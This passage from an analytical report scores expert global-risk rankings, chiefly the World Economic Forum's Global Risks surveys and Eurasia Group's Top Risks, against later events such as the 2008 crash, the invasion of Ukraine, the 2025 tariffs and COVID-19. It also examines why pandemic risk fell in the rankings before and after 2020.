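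The experts completed the next assessment in October 2008, within weeks of Lehman's failure, and again ranked a collapse in asset prices first on both lists. The World Economic Forum wrote in that edition, *Global Risks 2009* (2009), that the risks it had identified in 2007 and 2008 had "materialized with huge consequences". Share prices reached their low in March 2009 and then rose for most of a decade. The experts still ranked an asset price collapse first for likelihood in January 2010, and no comparable collapse occurred over the next ten years. They had ranked the risk fifth for likelihood before the crash and first when most of the losses had already happened.

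### Economic risks after the crash

An economic risk ranked first for impact every year from 2007 to 2014. It was asset price collapse from 2007 to 2010, fiscal crises in 2011 and 2014, and systemic financial failure in 2012 and 2013. The likelihood list changed sooner. The World Economic Forum's *9 years of the Global Risks report* (2015) points out that four of the five risks on that list in 2011 were environmental, when most countries were still struggling out of recession. Income disparity ranked first for likelihood from 2012 to 2014.

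Fiscal crises were a second success. Experts ranked them fourth for likelihood in January 2010, and Greece needed its first bailout that May. Ireland and Portugal followed, and the World Economic Forum puts the total for the three countries at €273 billion. Greece's trouble was already public when the ranking appeared, because its new government had admitted in October 2009 that the deficit was far larger than previously reported. A year before the ranking, the World Economic Forum had named six countries already running high deficits: the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Italy, Spain and Australia. All six had larger economies than Greece, Ireland and Portugal, which it did not name.

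A hard landing in China is the clearest of the early false alarms. It ranked fourth for likelihood in 2007 and second in 2009 and 2010. In 2009 the Forum defined it as a sudden drop in growth to 6% a year or below, making it one of the few entries in the series that can be scored without disputes over wording. Official growth stayed above 6% through 2018. China's statisticians first reported 6.1% for 2019 and later revised it to 6.0%, so growth was almost exactly at the threshold when the 2010 edition's ten-year window closed, but it had declined slowly over nine years. Growth fell to about 2% in 2020, but the pandemic caused that drop, and the windows had already closed.

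The warning was still reasonable. Demand for Chinese exports was collapsing when the experts made their assessment in October 2008, and in November the Chinese government announced a stimulus of 4 trillion yuan, then worth nearly $600 billion. The stimulus therefore belongs in the separate column for prevention. Another reason for caution is that many economists think China's official figures look too smooth. A scorer who used electricity consumption or freight volumes might find a sharper slowdown.

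The oil price shock, which ranked third for likelihood on the World Economic Forum's list in January 2007, is harder to code as a hit or a miss. According to the Forum, the price then rose from about $60 a barrel to $145 in July 2008, before falling below $40 by the end of that year. The rise was steep, but the Society of Actuaries' *Glossary of Risks* (2011), which updates the Forum's 2007 list, defines the risk as a steep price rise "due to major supply disruption", and strong demand explains much of the rise up to 2008.

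After 2008, oil stayed third on the impact list for two years but dropped out of the top five for likelihood. In 2009 the Forum's experts considered a price spike unlikely over the next twelve months. Calling the impact ranking a false alarm would therefore be unfair, and a shock did follow, at least by some definitions. Brent crude rose from about $75 in the summer of 2010 to about $125 in April 2011, after civil war had cut off most of Libya's exports. This rise fits the actuaries' definition better than the 2008 one and meets the threshold Szymanski's group used, a $40 change within a year. But it did much less damage to the world economy, and a scorer who requires a global downturn would not count it.

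In 2007, the experts considered a breakdown of critical information infrastructure (the computer networks on which banking, power and communications depend) the most likely risk. No global breakdown occurred in the following decade. In its 2015 retrospective, the World Economic Forum connected this ranking with Stuxnet, malware that became public in 2010. Stuxnet damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant but left the world's information networks running, so only a very lenient coder would count the ranking as a successful forecast.

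### Weapons of mass destruction and other unlikely disasters

Weapons of mass destruction ranked first for impact from 2017 to 2019 but were not in the top five for likelihood in any edition from 2007 to 2019. Their high impact rank is therefore not a false alarm, and the ten-year windows for those three editions remain open until January 2027, 2028 and 2029.

Even if those windows close without an attack, this will say little about whether the experts judged the danger correctly. Suppose that one expert puts the chance of an attack at 10% over ten years and another puts it at 1%, and that a reader begins by trusting them equally. If the decade passes quietly, the first expert gave that outcome a probability of 90% and the second gave it 99%. By Bayes' rule, the reader's confidence in the first expert should fall only from 50% to about 48%:

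0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.99) ≈ 0.48

If the attack happens, the same calculation gives 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.01), and confidence in the first expert rises to 91%. Readers can therefore learn a lot about a low-probability warning if the event occurs, but almost nothing from a decade without it.

Many such warnings can be tested together. If 30 unrelated disasters each had a 10% chance, as experts estimated, the chance that none would occur is 0.9 to the power of 30, or about 4%. If none occurred, that would be good evidence that the experts had exaggerated the risks. This test only works if the experts record their probabilities beforehand. A publisher that ranks a risk high without giving a probability can later say the risk was always unlikely, so no outcome could show that it was wrong.

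The argument works less well for risks with a high likelihood rank. Respondents who rank a risk first out of 20 or 30 for likelihood presumably believe that it has a fair chance of happening, so readers should trust them less if the risks they rank first repeatedly fail to occur. By its Brier score, though, the China warning of 2007 was not a bad forecast. Space Daily reported a somewhat higher probability for it than for an asset price collapse. At 20%, it scores 0.04 because the event did not happen. The asset price forecast, which people remember as a triumph, scores 0.77, which is far worse.

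### Where armed conflict stood before Ukraine

The ranking of armed conflict changed a good deal between 2007 and 2026, so whether the experts missed the war in Ukraine depends on the survey edition and the question.

| Edition | Position of armed conflict |
|---|---|
| 2007 | 3rd for impact, outside the top five for likelihood |
| 2011 | 3rd for impact, outside the top five for likelihood |
| 2015 | 1st for likelihood, 4th for impact |
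| 2016 | 4th for likelihood, outside the top five for impact |
| 2017 to 2019 | Outside both top fives |
| 2022 | Outside the top ten for two, five and ten years ahead |
| 2023 | Outside the top ten for two years ahead |
| 2024 | 5th for two years ahead |
| 2025 | 1st for the coming year, 3rd for two years ahead |
| 2026 | 2nd for the coming year, 5th for two years ahead |

Publishers' retrospectives are not always reliable on such rankings. In its January 2015 retrospective, the World Economic Forum wrote that geopolitical conflict had been in the top five for impact only once, in 2011. It overlooked 2007, when "interstate and civil wars" ranked third.

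Respondents to the survey for the Forum's 2022 edition clearly failed to anticipate Russia's invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, six weeks after publication. They had filled in the questionnaire between 8 September and 12 October 2021. FM magazine's *Climate issues top list of global risks, survey finds* prints the two main lists, one for the next two years and one for severity over ten years. Extreme weather leads the first and climate action failure the second, and neither includes armed conflict. Interstate conflict was also absent from the separate lists for two to five and five to ten years ahead. When the Forum asked which three risks had worsened most since the pandemic began, only 2.9% of respondents named interstate conflict, which put it 28th out of 37.

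This is partly because newspapers reported a new build-up of Russian troops near Ukraine at the end of October 2021, after the survey had closed. The World Economic Forum's staff could still take the news into account, and the text of its *Global Risks Report 2022* (2022) mentions military exercises around the Russia-Ukraine border. By the time the report was published, newspaper readers knew more about the danger than the respondents had in September.

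Business leaders closer to Russia had been more worried about interstate conflict. The Executive Opinion Survey, in which leaders name threats to their own country, covered 124 countries between May and September 2021. Interstate conflict ranked first in seven of them: Armenia, Estonia, Georgia, Latvia, Lithuania, Russia and Tajikistan. In Ukraine it tied for third, behind economic stagnation and state collapse. Leaders in the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Germany did not put it in their top five.

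By the end of September 2022, three of the seven countries had fought another state, a far higher rate than among the other 117. Russia had invaded Ukraine, Armenian and Azerbaijani troops had fought along their border, and so had Tajik and Kyrgyz forces. However, predictions based only on recent conflicts and troop movements would also have done well, since Armenia had fought Azerbaijan in 2020, Tajikistan had fought Kyrgyzstan in April 2021, and Russia had massed troops near Ukraine that spring. The comparison still shows that a war a few hundred respondents have good reason to fear can't reach the top ten of a worldwide ranking if most of the others live far away and have different worries.

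The next survey, reported in the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2023* (2023), ran from 7 September to 5 October 2022, when the war was in its seventh month. Respondents ranked a cost-of-living crisis first for the next two years and still left interstate conflict outside the top ten. Many may have chosen the war's consequences, such as high energy and food prices, instead of the war itself. Armed conflict had ranked first for likelihood in 2015, but it did not top a list again until January 2025, when it came first for the coming year.

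### The inflation of 2021 to 2023

In 2009 the World Economic Forum warned of deflation in the short term. It also warned that heavy spending by governments and central banks to counter the financial crisis could cause inflation in the long term. Inflation in rich countries then stayed low for a decade before it rose.

Respondents to the survey for the January 2021 edition named price instability and commodity shocks among their main concerns for the medium term (several years ahead). By September 2021, when respondents were filling in the next questionnaire, US consumer prices were already 5.4% higher than a year before. Yet price instability was not in that survey's top ten for any of the three periods or for severity. Only 3.3% of respondents named it among the three risks that had worsened most, which put it 26th out of 37. Inflation peaked in 2022 at 9.1% in the United States and above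 10% in the euro area.

Respondents to the 2022 edition failed to anticipate the rise in inflation, though those surveyed for the 2021 edition perhaps deserve partial credit because they expected it, but later than it came. The World Economic Forum took credit for the earlier warning, writing in January 2022 that inflation and other economic risks had become "clear and present dangers". It did not comment on why its latest respondents had ranked inflation so low. Many central bankers made a similar mistake in 2021, believing that the price rises would soon pass.

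Local knowledge helped leaders anticipate inflation in Hungary and Laos, but not in Saudi Arabia or Turkey. Leaders in Hungary, Laos, Malawi, Saudi Arabia and Yemen chose price instability most often as a threat to their own country. Annual inflation later passed 25% in Hungary, the highest in the European Union, and 40% in Laos, but stayed below 4% in Saudi Arabia. Leaders in Turkey left inflation out of their top five, although it was already almost 20% there. It reached 85% in October 2022.

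In January 2023, with inflation near its peak, a cost-of-living crisis ranked first in the World Economic Forum's survey of risks over the next two years. Inflation then fell faster than most people had feared. Its rank as a risk also fell, to 29th in January 2025, before rising to 21st in January 2026.

### The tariffs of 2025

Trade conflict ranked high long before it happened. "Retrenchment from globalisation", a turn towards protectionism, came second for impact every year from 2007 to 2010, then dropped out of the top fives. The United States and China began raising tariffs on each other's goods in 2018, when neither top five contained an economic risk. The first trade war was therefore missing from the 2018 top fives, although it fell within the ten-year windows of the 2009 and 2010 editions.

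The Forum added geoeconomic confrontation to its list for the autumn 2021 survey. Respondents ranked it outside the top ten for the next two years but seventh for two to five years ahead, or January 2024 to January 2027. Seventh place fails the top-five test, but few entries in the series have come so close to the right years, even though respondents could not have known who would win the 2024 American election.

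Respondents to the survey for the 2025 edition answered in September and October 2024, when Donald Trump was campaigning on a promise to tax all imports. They ranked geoeconomic confrontation third for the coming year but only ninth for the next two years. Starting in February 2025, Trump raised American tariffs to their highest average level since the 1930s. If only the top five risks count as predictions, the one-year list was a hit and the two-year list a miss, even though the two-year period includes the coming year.

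It is also debatable whether the tariffs caused a "material crisis on a global scale", the wording for the coming year. They disrupted trade, and share prices fell sharply in April 2025, but the world economy kept growing. The result is a hit if the tariffs themselves count, but a false alarm if a global crisis is required.

Geoeconomic confrontation moved to first place on both lists in January 2026. Respondents had answered in August and September 2025, when the tariffs were already in force. RTÉ's *Economic confrontation replaces armed conflict as top risk in WEF survey* reports that Saadia Zahidi, a managing director at the Forum, gave rising tariffs, checks on foreign investment and tighter controls on critical minerals as examples of the risk. All three were already happening, so the ranking can count as foresight only if the confrontation gets much worse by 2028.

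### The war on Iran

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, again about six weeks after the Forum published its report. This time armed conflict ranked second for 2026 and fifth for the next two years. The first ranking after the start of the war is due in January 2027.

This counts as a hit under the rules above, but an easy one, because the Forum's broad definition of armed conflict already covered the wars in Ukraine and Sudan on publication day. Israel and the United States had also bombed Iran in June 2025, two months before the survey opened. The survey had a single option for armed conflict, so we can't tell how many of the respondents who chose it were thinking of Iran.

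The Forum's list was once more precise. In 2009 it had separate entries for a conflict between the United States and Iran, a conflict between the United States and North Korea, the violence in Iraq, and the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. The experts considered war between the United States and Iran less likely than the year before, because a new American administration was about to take office, and no such war broke out in the following decade. Precise entries also make it easier to see the delay between an assessment and its publication. In October 2008 the experts saw no change in the likelihood of greater tension between Israel and the Palestinians, but Israeli troops had entered Gaza by the time the report went to press, and the Forum had to add a note saying when the judgement was made.

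### Eurasia Group grades itself

Eurasia Group's yearly Top Risks list names countries and leaders, so readers can often tell afterwards whether it was right. Ian Bremmer and Cliff Kupchan, the firm's president and chairman, write the list. The firm's media company, GZERO Media, reviews the results each year before the next list appears.

For 2022, Bremmer and Kupchan ranked China's zero-COVID policy first and Russia fifth. They expected that diplomacy would probably prevent a full invasion of Ukraine. GZERO Media's *A look back at “Top Risks 2022”* says they got this wrong. They had also listed a migration crisis in Europe among their "red herrings", or overrated risks, but the invasion drove millions of Ukrainians into neighbouring countries. The two analysts still did better than the Forum's respondents, in that they discussed the right danger and committed to a view. Their forecast was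 a serious failure if "probably" meant 95%, but if it meant 60%, it was the kind of error any honest forecaster sometimes makes.

The same review gives no verdict on six of the ten risks, including Iran, Turkey and the power of technology companies. The reviewer credits the analysts with foreseeing China's troubles and a peaceful transfer of power in Brazil. Supporters of Brazil's defeated president stormed the country's Congress on 8 January 2023, after the review was published. The new president was already in office, so the verdict may well be right, but the attack shows the danger of grading forecasts before the period they cover has ended.

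GZERO Media's *A look back at the Top Risks of 2024* reviews all ten items and doesn't call any of them wrong. It describes the forecast of a wider war in the Middle East as "dead-on", but adds that the war could have been much more destructive. It also praises the forecast of a partitioned Ukraine, although Russia already held almost a fifth of the country when the year began, and predicting no change would have done equally well. It commends the analysts for ranking economic strain from high interest rates only eighth, because large debt defaults had not followed, so an item could earn credit whether or not the danger materialized.

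GZERO Media's *Top risks of 2025, reviewed* gives tougher verdicts. It rates a breakdown in relations between the United States and China, third on the list, as the year's least accurate forecast, because the two governments stepped back from their trade fight. The analysts were right that Trump would raise tariffs sharply, but they expected the dollar to rise and it fell, and they overestimated the damage to the American economy. Their best forecast concerned Iran, sixth on the list. They wrote that any Iranian move that alarmed Israel would provoke swift Israeli and American strikes, and the twelve-day war followed in June 2025. That forecast named the countries and the kind of attack, so it deserves more credit than a high rank for armed conflict in general.

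The reviews' admissions of error are credible, because a firm that sells forecasts has no reason to invent them. The reviews also show the original claims next to the outcomes, so outsiders can judge for themselves. The praise deserves less trust, partly because GZERO belongs to Eurasia Group and, as the 2024 review discloses, Willis Sparks of GZERO had contributed to the lists for 20 years. Nobody published criteria in January for judging the claims in December, and the forecasts had no probabilities to score. The 2025 review describes two of the ten forecasts as "an easy call" but gives them the same approval as difficult ones.

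Because the reviewer starts from the ten items on the list, it is also easier to find risks the analysts exaggerated than risks they missed. The fall of Syria's president Bashar al-Assad in December 2024 appears in the review only because it bears on an item about the Middle East. A fair assessment would also start from a list of the year's largest events, compiled by someone else, and check how many the analysts had foreseen.

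### The cases coded

The table applies the top-five rule to the cases above. These cases are famous successes, failures and alarms, not a random sample, so the share of hits among them is not a meaningful hit rate. Eurasia Group's items come last and are coded by what the analysts wrote about each one, not by its rank.

| Case | Position before | What happened | Position after | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
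| Asset price collapse | 2007 (assessed in 2006): 5th for likelihood, 1st for impact | Financial crisis of 2008 | 2009: 1st for both | Hit |
| Oil price shock | 2007 (assessed in 2006): 3rd for likelihood | Price rose from $60 to $145 by July 2008 | 2009: 3rd for impact | Hit, if the cause doesn't matter |
| Information infrastructure breakdown | 2007 (assessed in 2006): 1st for likelihood | No global breakdown by 2017 | 2008: outside both top fives | False alarm |
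| Hard landing in China | 2009 (assessed in October 2008): 2nd for likelihood | Growth stayed above 6% until 2018 | 2010: 2nd for likelihood | False alarm, possibly prevented |
| Oil price shock after 2008 | 2009 (assessed in October 2008): 3rd for impact only | Sharp rise in 2011, limited damage | 2012: 5th for impact, with food prices | Undecidable |
| Second asset price collapse | 2010: 1st for likelihood and impact | None by January 2020 | 2011: 4th for impact | False alarm |
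| Fiscal crises | 2010: 4th for likelihood | Bailouts of Greece, Ireland and Portugal | 2011: 1st for impact | Hit |
| Weapons of mass destruction | 2017 to 2019: 1st for impact only | Windows still open | 2020: 2nd for impact | Undecidable |
| Trade war of 2018 | 2018: outside both top fives | American and Chinese tariffs | 2019: outside both top fives | Miss |
| Invasion of Ukraine | 2022 (September to October 2021): outside the top ten | Invasion on 24 February 2022 | 2023: outside the top ten | Miss |
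| Inflation | 2022 (September to October 2021): outside the top ten | Peak in 2022 | 2023: cost of living 1st | Miss |
| Tariffs of 2025 | 2025 (September to October 2024): 3rd for one year, 9th for two | Highest American tariffs since the 1930s | 2026: 1st for both | Hit for one year, miss for two |
| War on Iran | 2026 (August to September 2025): 2nd for one year, 5th for two | War from 28 February 2026 | Due in January 2027 | Hit, on a very broad entry |
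| Eurasia Group: Russia and Ukraine | 2022: 5th, full invasion thought unlikely | Full invasion | Not compared | Miss |
| Eurasia Group: US-China breakdown | 2025: 3rd | Trade fight, then a truce | Not compared | False alarm |
| Eurasia Group: strikes on Iran | 2025: 6th | Twelve-day war in June 2025 | Not compared | Hit |

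## The pandemic that fell down the rankings before it came

Knutson (2020), in *The World Economic Forum on Pandemic Alert*, points out that the Forum released its 2020 Global Risks Report on 15 January, eight days before the Chinese government locked down Wuhan. Respondents had ranked infectious disease tenth for impact and outside the top ten for likelihood. They had answered in the autumn of 2019, before doctors in Wuhan noticed the first cases, so they could not have foreseen COVID-19 itself, but they could have known roughly how often pandemics happen and how much harm they do. Infectious disease had ranked second for impact in the 2015 edition, so the impact ranking had moved in the wrong direction by 2020.

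### From the top five to 27th place

In 2022 the Forum replaced its separate likelihood and impact scores with a single severity ranking, so the recent ranks don't continue either of the older series.

| Edition | Likelihood | Impact | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 and 2008 | Outside the top five | Top five | Not asked |
| 2009 to 2014 | Outside the top five | Outside the top five | Not asked |
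| 2015 | Outside the top ten | 2nd | Not asked |
| 2016 to 2019 | Outside the top five | Outside the top five | Not asked |
| 2020 | Outside the top ten | 10th | Not asked |
| 2021 | 4th | 1st | Not asked |
| 2022 | Not asked | Not asked | 6th over ten years |
| 2024 | Not asked | Not asked | 23rd over two years, 19th over ten |
| 2025 | Not asked | Not asked | 27th over two years |
| 2026 | Not asked | Not asked | 27th over two years, 22nd over ten |

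Journalists disagree about the early years. StrategicRisk's *The COVID-19 pandemic shows we must reduce our blind spots to risk* gives 2015 as the only year in which infectious disease reached a top five, but it also did so in 2007 and 2008. Down To Earth's *Infectious diseases bigger global threat than climate change* (2021) reports that infectious disease also ranked first for impact in 2006, but the Forum's yearly series of rankings only begins in 2007.

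Pandemics ranked high in 2007 and 2008, after the SARS outbreak of 2003 and several years of news about avian influenza. They dropped out of the top five for impact in January 2009. That June, the World Health Organization (WHO) declared swine flu a pandemic, and later estimates put its first-year deaths at 150,000 to 575,000. Infectious disease still did not return to the top five until the 2015 edition.

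Respondents to that edition answered while Ebola was spreading in West Africa, and the WHO declared an international emergency in August 2014. The epidemic killed about 11,000 people, far fewer than swine flu, but it killed about 40% of those known to be infected and dominated the news in Europe and America for weeks. Salience bias would explain why Ebola moved the ranking and swine flu did not. Respondents may also have had a better reason for reacting less to swine flu. It turned out milder than experts had feared, so some may have concluded that the next pandemic would do less damage too. But one mild pandemic is weak evidence for that, since the influenza of 1918 killed perhaps 50 million people.

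Because of COVID-19, infectious disease ranked first for impact and fourth for likelihood in the World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2021* (2021). Asked when each risk would become a critical threat to the world, 58% of respondents said infectious disease would do so within two years, a higher share than for any other risk. By the time the report came out, COVID-19 had killed more than two million people, so respondents were describing a threat that already existed.

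The risk then fell quickly in the rankings. *How misperceptions of risk could undermine global risk resilience*, an article by Iannuzzi Zubler, a manager at the insurer Zurich, contrasts sixth place in 2022 with 23rd place in 2024. Part of that gap comes from how the ranks were measured. The 2022 rank covers ten years, while the 23rd place covers two, and the ten-year rank for 2024 is 19th. Between the two surveys, the Forum also switched from having respondents order nine chosen risks to having them score every risk. The older method gives a higher rank to a risk that a large minority puts near the top.

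A fall of 13 places is still large, and the decline continued after the method stabilized. Between 2024 and 2026, infectious disease fell from 23rd to 27th in the two-year ranking and from 19th to 22nd in the ten-year ranking. In the World Economic Forum's 2026 survey, about 1% of respondents picked it as the risk most likely to cause a global crisis that year. Infectious disease reached the bottom quarter of the two-year ranking less than three years after the WHO ended the COVID-19 emergency in May 2023.

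An average over the whole series hides these swings. In a review of its first 20 editions, the World Economic Forum found that infectious disease had ranked above the average for all risks. A reader who saw only that result might think respondents had taken pandemics fairly seriously throughout.

### Insurers' experts, actuaries and large companies

The Forum's respondents were not unusual. The French insurer AXA surveyed 2,700 experts in 54 countries for its 2020 report on future risks. According to Atlas Magazine's *Ranking of emerging risks in 2020* (2021), 56% of them named pandemics and infectious diseases among the main emerging risks, up from 23% a year earlier, moving the risk from eighth place to first. Climate change fell from 67% to 54%, perhaps only because some respondents chose pandemics instead.

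*14th Survey of Emerging Risks* (Rudolph, 2021) reports that 45% of the actuaries and other risk managers surveyed in November 2020 put pandemics among their top five emerging risks, up from 22% a year earlier. This was the highest share for pandemics in the survey's history, although climate change and cyber risks still ranked higher. The 22% recorded shortly before COVID-19 is about the share that would have included pandemics if all respondents had picked five of the 23 risks at random.

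The increase in 2020 was not necessarily a mistake. Most COVID-19 deaths were still to come that November, and a risk manager had good reason to worry about 2021. Rudolph still names recency bias as a steady influence on this survey and others like it. Tropical storms were an exception in his results. They were among the risks respondents chose least, even though the 2020 Atlantic hurricane season broke records and typhoons devastated parts of the Philippines. A recent disaster doesn't automatically raise a risk's share, especially when respondents have only five choices and a larger disaster is also recent.

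He also suggests reading the results as a contrarian indicator, by looking at the bottom of the list for dangers that people are neglecting. The two risks chosen least often in November 2020 were earthquakes and energy price shocks. Gas prices in Europe reached record levels in 2021 and 2022, and earthquakes killed more than 50,000 people in Turkey and Syria in February 2023. A low rank in that survey was clearly no reason to dismiss a risk, but two cases don't establish a rule, and large earthquakes happen every few years anyway.

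The Forum's special survey on the consequences of COVID-19, run in April 2020, shows that people can underrate a pandemic even while it is happening. According to the trade magazine Carrier Management, 350 risk professionals considered 31 possible consequences over the next 18 months. Only 30% thought another global outbreak, of COVID-19 or of a different disease, was likely, while more than two-thirds named a prolonged global recession as a top worry for their own business. Several more waves of COVID-19 followed in those 18 months and killed far more people than the first. The recession was deep but short, and the world economy grew strongly in 2021.

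Companies listed on American stock exchanges must describe the main risks to their business in a yearly filing, which provides evidence from outside surveys. In *Majority of Fortune 500 Companies in 2018 Did Not Recognize Risk*, MacDonald, Endres-Dighe and colleagues (2021) used software to search the risk sections of 463 filings by the largest American companies for three words, then read the surrounding text to make sure that it concerned disease. "Pandemic" appeared in 33% of the filings, "epidemic" in 15% and "outbreak" in 13%. Their figures for how often the words appeared together imply that about 57% of the companies used none of them.

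Ten of the 11 hotel, restaurant and leisure companies used at least one of the words, which makes some sense because their customers are among the first to stay at home in an epidemic. None of the 11 companies that make vehicles or parts did, although their industry bought many of its parts from China. Ford and Tesla were among the manufacturers that had to close plants in early 2020.

The study shows less about preparation than its title suggests. Lawyers draft these sections partly to protect companies from lawsuits, so a mention of pandemics may be a stock phrase that no manager ever acted on. MacDonald and colleagues acknowledge that they did not judge the quality of the descriptions or search for other terms, so a company that wrote only about "public health emergencies" would count as not mentioning pandemics. They also did not check how many filings mentioned earthquakes or wars, so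 we can't tell whether companies neglected pandemics in particular or rare disasters in general. Because they examined a single year, their results show that awareness was low but not whether it had fallen since Ebola.

### What a well-informed respondent could have said in 2019

A respondent in 2019 could have estimated the risk of a deadly pandemic from how often they had happened before. Four influenza pandemics began in the hundred years up to 2018, in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009. The first three each killed about a million people or more, which suggests a chance of about 3% in any one year of a pandemic that deadly.

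The hydrologist Marco Marani and colleagues used a more careful method in a 2021 article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They fitted a statistical model to records of epidemics since 1600 and put the yearly chance of a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 at about 2%. If the chance is 2% every year, whatever happened the year before, the chance of getting through ten years without such a pandemic is 0.98 multiplied by itself ten times. The chance of at least one is therefore

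1 − 0.98^10 ≈ 0.18

or about 18%. The simple count of 3% a year gives 26%. Someone who thought that only the influenza of 1918 was comparable would use 1% a year and get just under 10%. A well-informed respondent could thus have defended any figure from about 10% to 25% for the decade from 2020, but hardly 1% and hardly 60%.

Most of the other risks on the list had more than an 18% chance of occurring. Under this report's strict coding of the 2015 edition, about 12 of 28 risks (43%) occurred within ten years. A risk with an 18% chance belongs in the lower half of such a list, so respondents may have been right to leave it out of the top ten for likelihood. COVID-19 still counts as a miss for that ranking. A forecaster who had given it an 18% chance would also have scored poorly, with a Brier score of 0.67, even though that forecast could have been the best one available.

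This defence only works if respondents were thinking of a pandemic as large as COVID-19. According to Knutson, the Forum defined a global risk at the time as an event that can cause "significant negative impact for several countries or industries" within ten years. SARS in 2003, swine flu in 2009, Ebola in 2014 and Zika in 2016 arguably all met that standard. Four such outbreaks in the 17 years up to 2019 imply about a 90% chance of at least one more within ten years. By the Forum's definition, infectious disease should therefore have ranked near the top for likelihood.

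The fall in the impact ranking is harder to defend. The impact question was conditional on a pandemic happening, so the chance of one should not have affected the answer. Little had changed since 2014 to make a pandemic less harmful, and no one had discovered that the 1918 pandemic killed fewer people than historians believed. In 2017, governments and charities had founded an organisation to speed up vaccine development, which helped later. But airlines carried about a third more passengers in 2019 than in 2014, and more manufacturers depended on parts from a few Chinese provinces.

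A rank can also fall because other risks rise. Respondents had become much more worried about the environment, and the top five risks for impact in 2020 included climate action failure, biodiversity loss, extreme weather and water crises. The Forum had also changed the scale from seven points to five, which may have moved some ranks. Some of the increased worry about the environment was justified, since climate change may do enormous damage over many decades, but no storm, flood or heatwave of the previous century had killed nearly as many people as the influenza of 1918. The next survey is also evidence that respondents had not compared the risks carefully. They moved infectious disease from tenth to first for impact within a year because they had experienced COVID-19, although a far deadlier pandemic was already on record.

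Multiplying likelihood by impact shows why a risk with a modest likelihood can still deserve high priority. Influenza pandemics killed over 50 million people in the hundred years up to 2018, an average of about 500,000 a year. Storms, floods, earthquakes and other natural disasters have killed roughly 50,000 a year in recent decades. Nearly all of the pandemic deaths were in the 1918 pandemic, and better hospitals and vaccines would probably keep a similar virus from killing as many people today. But even if modern medicine cut the toll by four-fifths, the yearly average would still be about twice that of natural disasters. The 2020 edition ranked likelihood and impact in separate lists, so readers couldn't see this from the rankings. Pandemic risk was outside one top ten and last in the other, which gave them little reason to put it first in a budget.

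At 2% a year, the chance of a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 is about 4% over two years. If respondents to the 2026 edition lowered their severity scores for improbable events, ranking infectious disease 27th over two years is defensible. Over ten years the chance is more than four times as high, yet infectious disease rises only to 22nd, partly because other risks also become more likely over a longer period. If respondents meant to score damage alone, both ranks are far too low.

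### How the Forum and its partners explained the fall

In an article on 24 March 2020, the Forum's president, Børge Brende, asked why the crisis seemed to have come from nowhere when the Forum had recognised the danger for years. He answered that people feel threatened by risks they have met themselves or seen in the media, and overlook the rest. As concern about Ebola faded after 2016, climate issues began to dominate the survey and displaced infectious disease. According to StrategicRisk, Brende believed the danger of a pandemic had been growing during those years.

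This explanation fits the peaks of 2015 and 2021 well, but it fits the absence of a peak after swine flu less well. It is also an unusually frank admission for a publisher, because it means the rankings partly reflect what has been in the news. (The next section describes how to test for that.) Brende attributed the problem to human nature, but the Forum had some control over it. It chose the respondents, wrote the questions and decided how many risks to include. It could, for example, have printed the number of pandemics in the past century next to the question and checked whether the answers changed.

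In its report on the special survey of April 2020, the Forum described a "panic–neglect cycle", in which people forget pandemics for long periods until an outbreak reminds them. During the quiet periods, it said in a passage quoted by Carrier Management, governments take no action and overlook early warnings. Pandemics' rankings since 2022 have followed this pattern closely, even though the Forum and its partners had by then explained the problem to respondents and readers several times.

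Emilio Granados Franco, who led the work on the 2020 edition, gave Knutson a different defence. He said the 2016 edition had warned that Ebola would not be the last pandemic and that outbreaks would probably become more complex. Knutson noted that every edition had included infectious disease among the threats. The World Economic Forum also cited its earlier warnings in the preface to its 2021 edition. In 2006 it had warned of a "lethal flu, its spread facilitated by global travel patterns", which would severely impair travel, tourism, manufacturing and retail supply chains. In 2007 it had described a pandemic made worse by false information that spread alongside the virus.

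Those two passages hold up well. Airlines, hotels and factories suffered in 2020 much as the Forum had described, and rumours about the virus and the vaccines did a lot of harm. The other warnings in the preface are weaker evidence. The 2013 edition dealt with antibiotic-resistant bacteria, a serious but much slower danger. The statement that Ebola would not be the last pandemic was almost certain to be true, because it gave no date or minimum size. The publisher can also mention a risk without moving any other risk down, which it can't do when it ranks one high.

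The 2020 edition deserves more credit for its text than for its ranking. It stated that health systems worldwide were "still under-prepared for significant outbreaks" of emerging diseases, and gave as an example SARS, whose virus is a close relative of the one that causes COVID-19. In October 2019, while respondents were filling in the questionnaire, the Forum also helped to run Event 201, a crisis exercise in New York in which participants had to manage an imaginary coronavirus that killed 65 million people in 18 months. The Forum's staff and the specialists they worked with were thus paying close attention to pandemics, but the larger group that determined the ranking was not, and the headlines came from the ranking.

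Zurich was a partner in producing the report, but Iannuzzi Zubler is blunter about the survey than the Forum was. She writes that COVID-19 did not significantly change the probability or severity of epidemics, while concern about them dropped sharply within about a year. Her only support is a chart from Zurich's own risk data, which shows little change in its health indicators, and she states no probability. Her basic argument is still sound. If the chance of a pandemic is about 2% a year, it was still about 2% in the year after COVID-19.

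It is hard to see how better protection against pandemics could justify the fall from first place to the bottom third. Scientists can design a vaccine within days of reading a virus's genetic code, and in May 2025 the WHO's member states adopted an agreement on pandemics. Both may reduce the damage of the next pandemic. But the United States has since left the WHO and cut its spending on global health, and avian influenza has been spreading among American dairy cattle since 2024. A respondent could conclude from these developments that the danger is somewhat lower or somewhat higher than in 2019.

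The World Economic Forum also warned in 2021 that if governments used COVID-19 only to prepare for another pandemic, the world would be "planning for the last crisis rather than anticipating the next". That is good advice for people who are preparing only for pandemics, but survey respondents had almost stopped listing pandemics before governments had finished learning from COVID-19.

### Britain ranked the risk high and was still unprepared

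The British government has published a National Risk Register since 2008. Officials and scientific advisers compile it for emergency planners, without a survey of business leaders. They estimate how likely each emergency is within the next few years and how much damage it would do in a bad but realistic case. Throughout the decade before COVID-19, they gave pandemic influenza the highest impact rating. In the 2015 edition, they estimated the chance of an influenza pandemic within five years at between 1 in 20 and 1 in 2.

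Both judgements were sound. Four influenza pandemics in a century imply a chance of about 18% of one in any five years. That lies within the official range of 5% to 50%, although a range that wide would include most plausible estimates. The rating also stayed high when pandemics were out of the news. A register based on historical rates and detailed scenarios seems much less prone to swings like those in the Forum's ranking.

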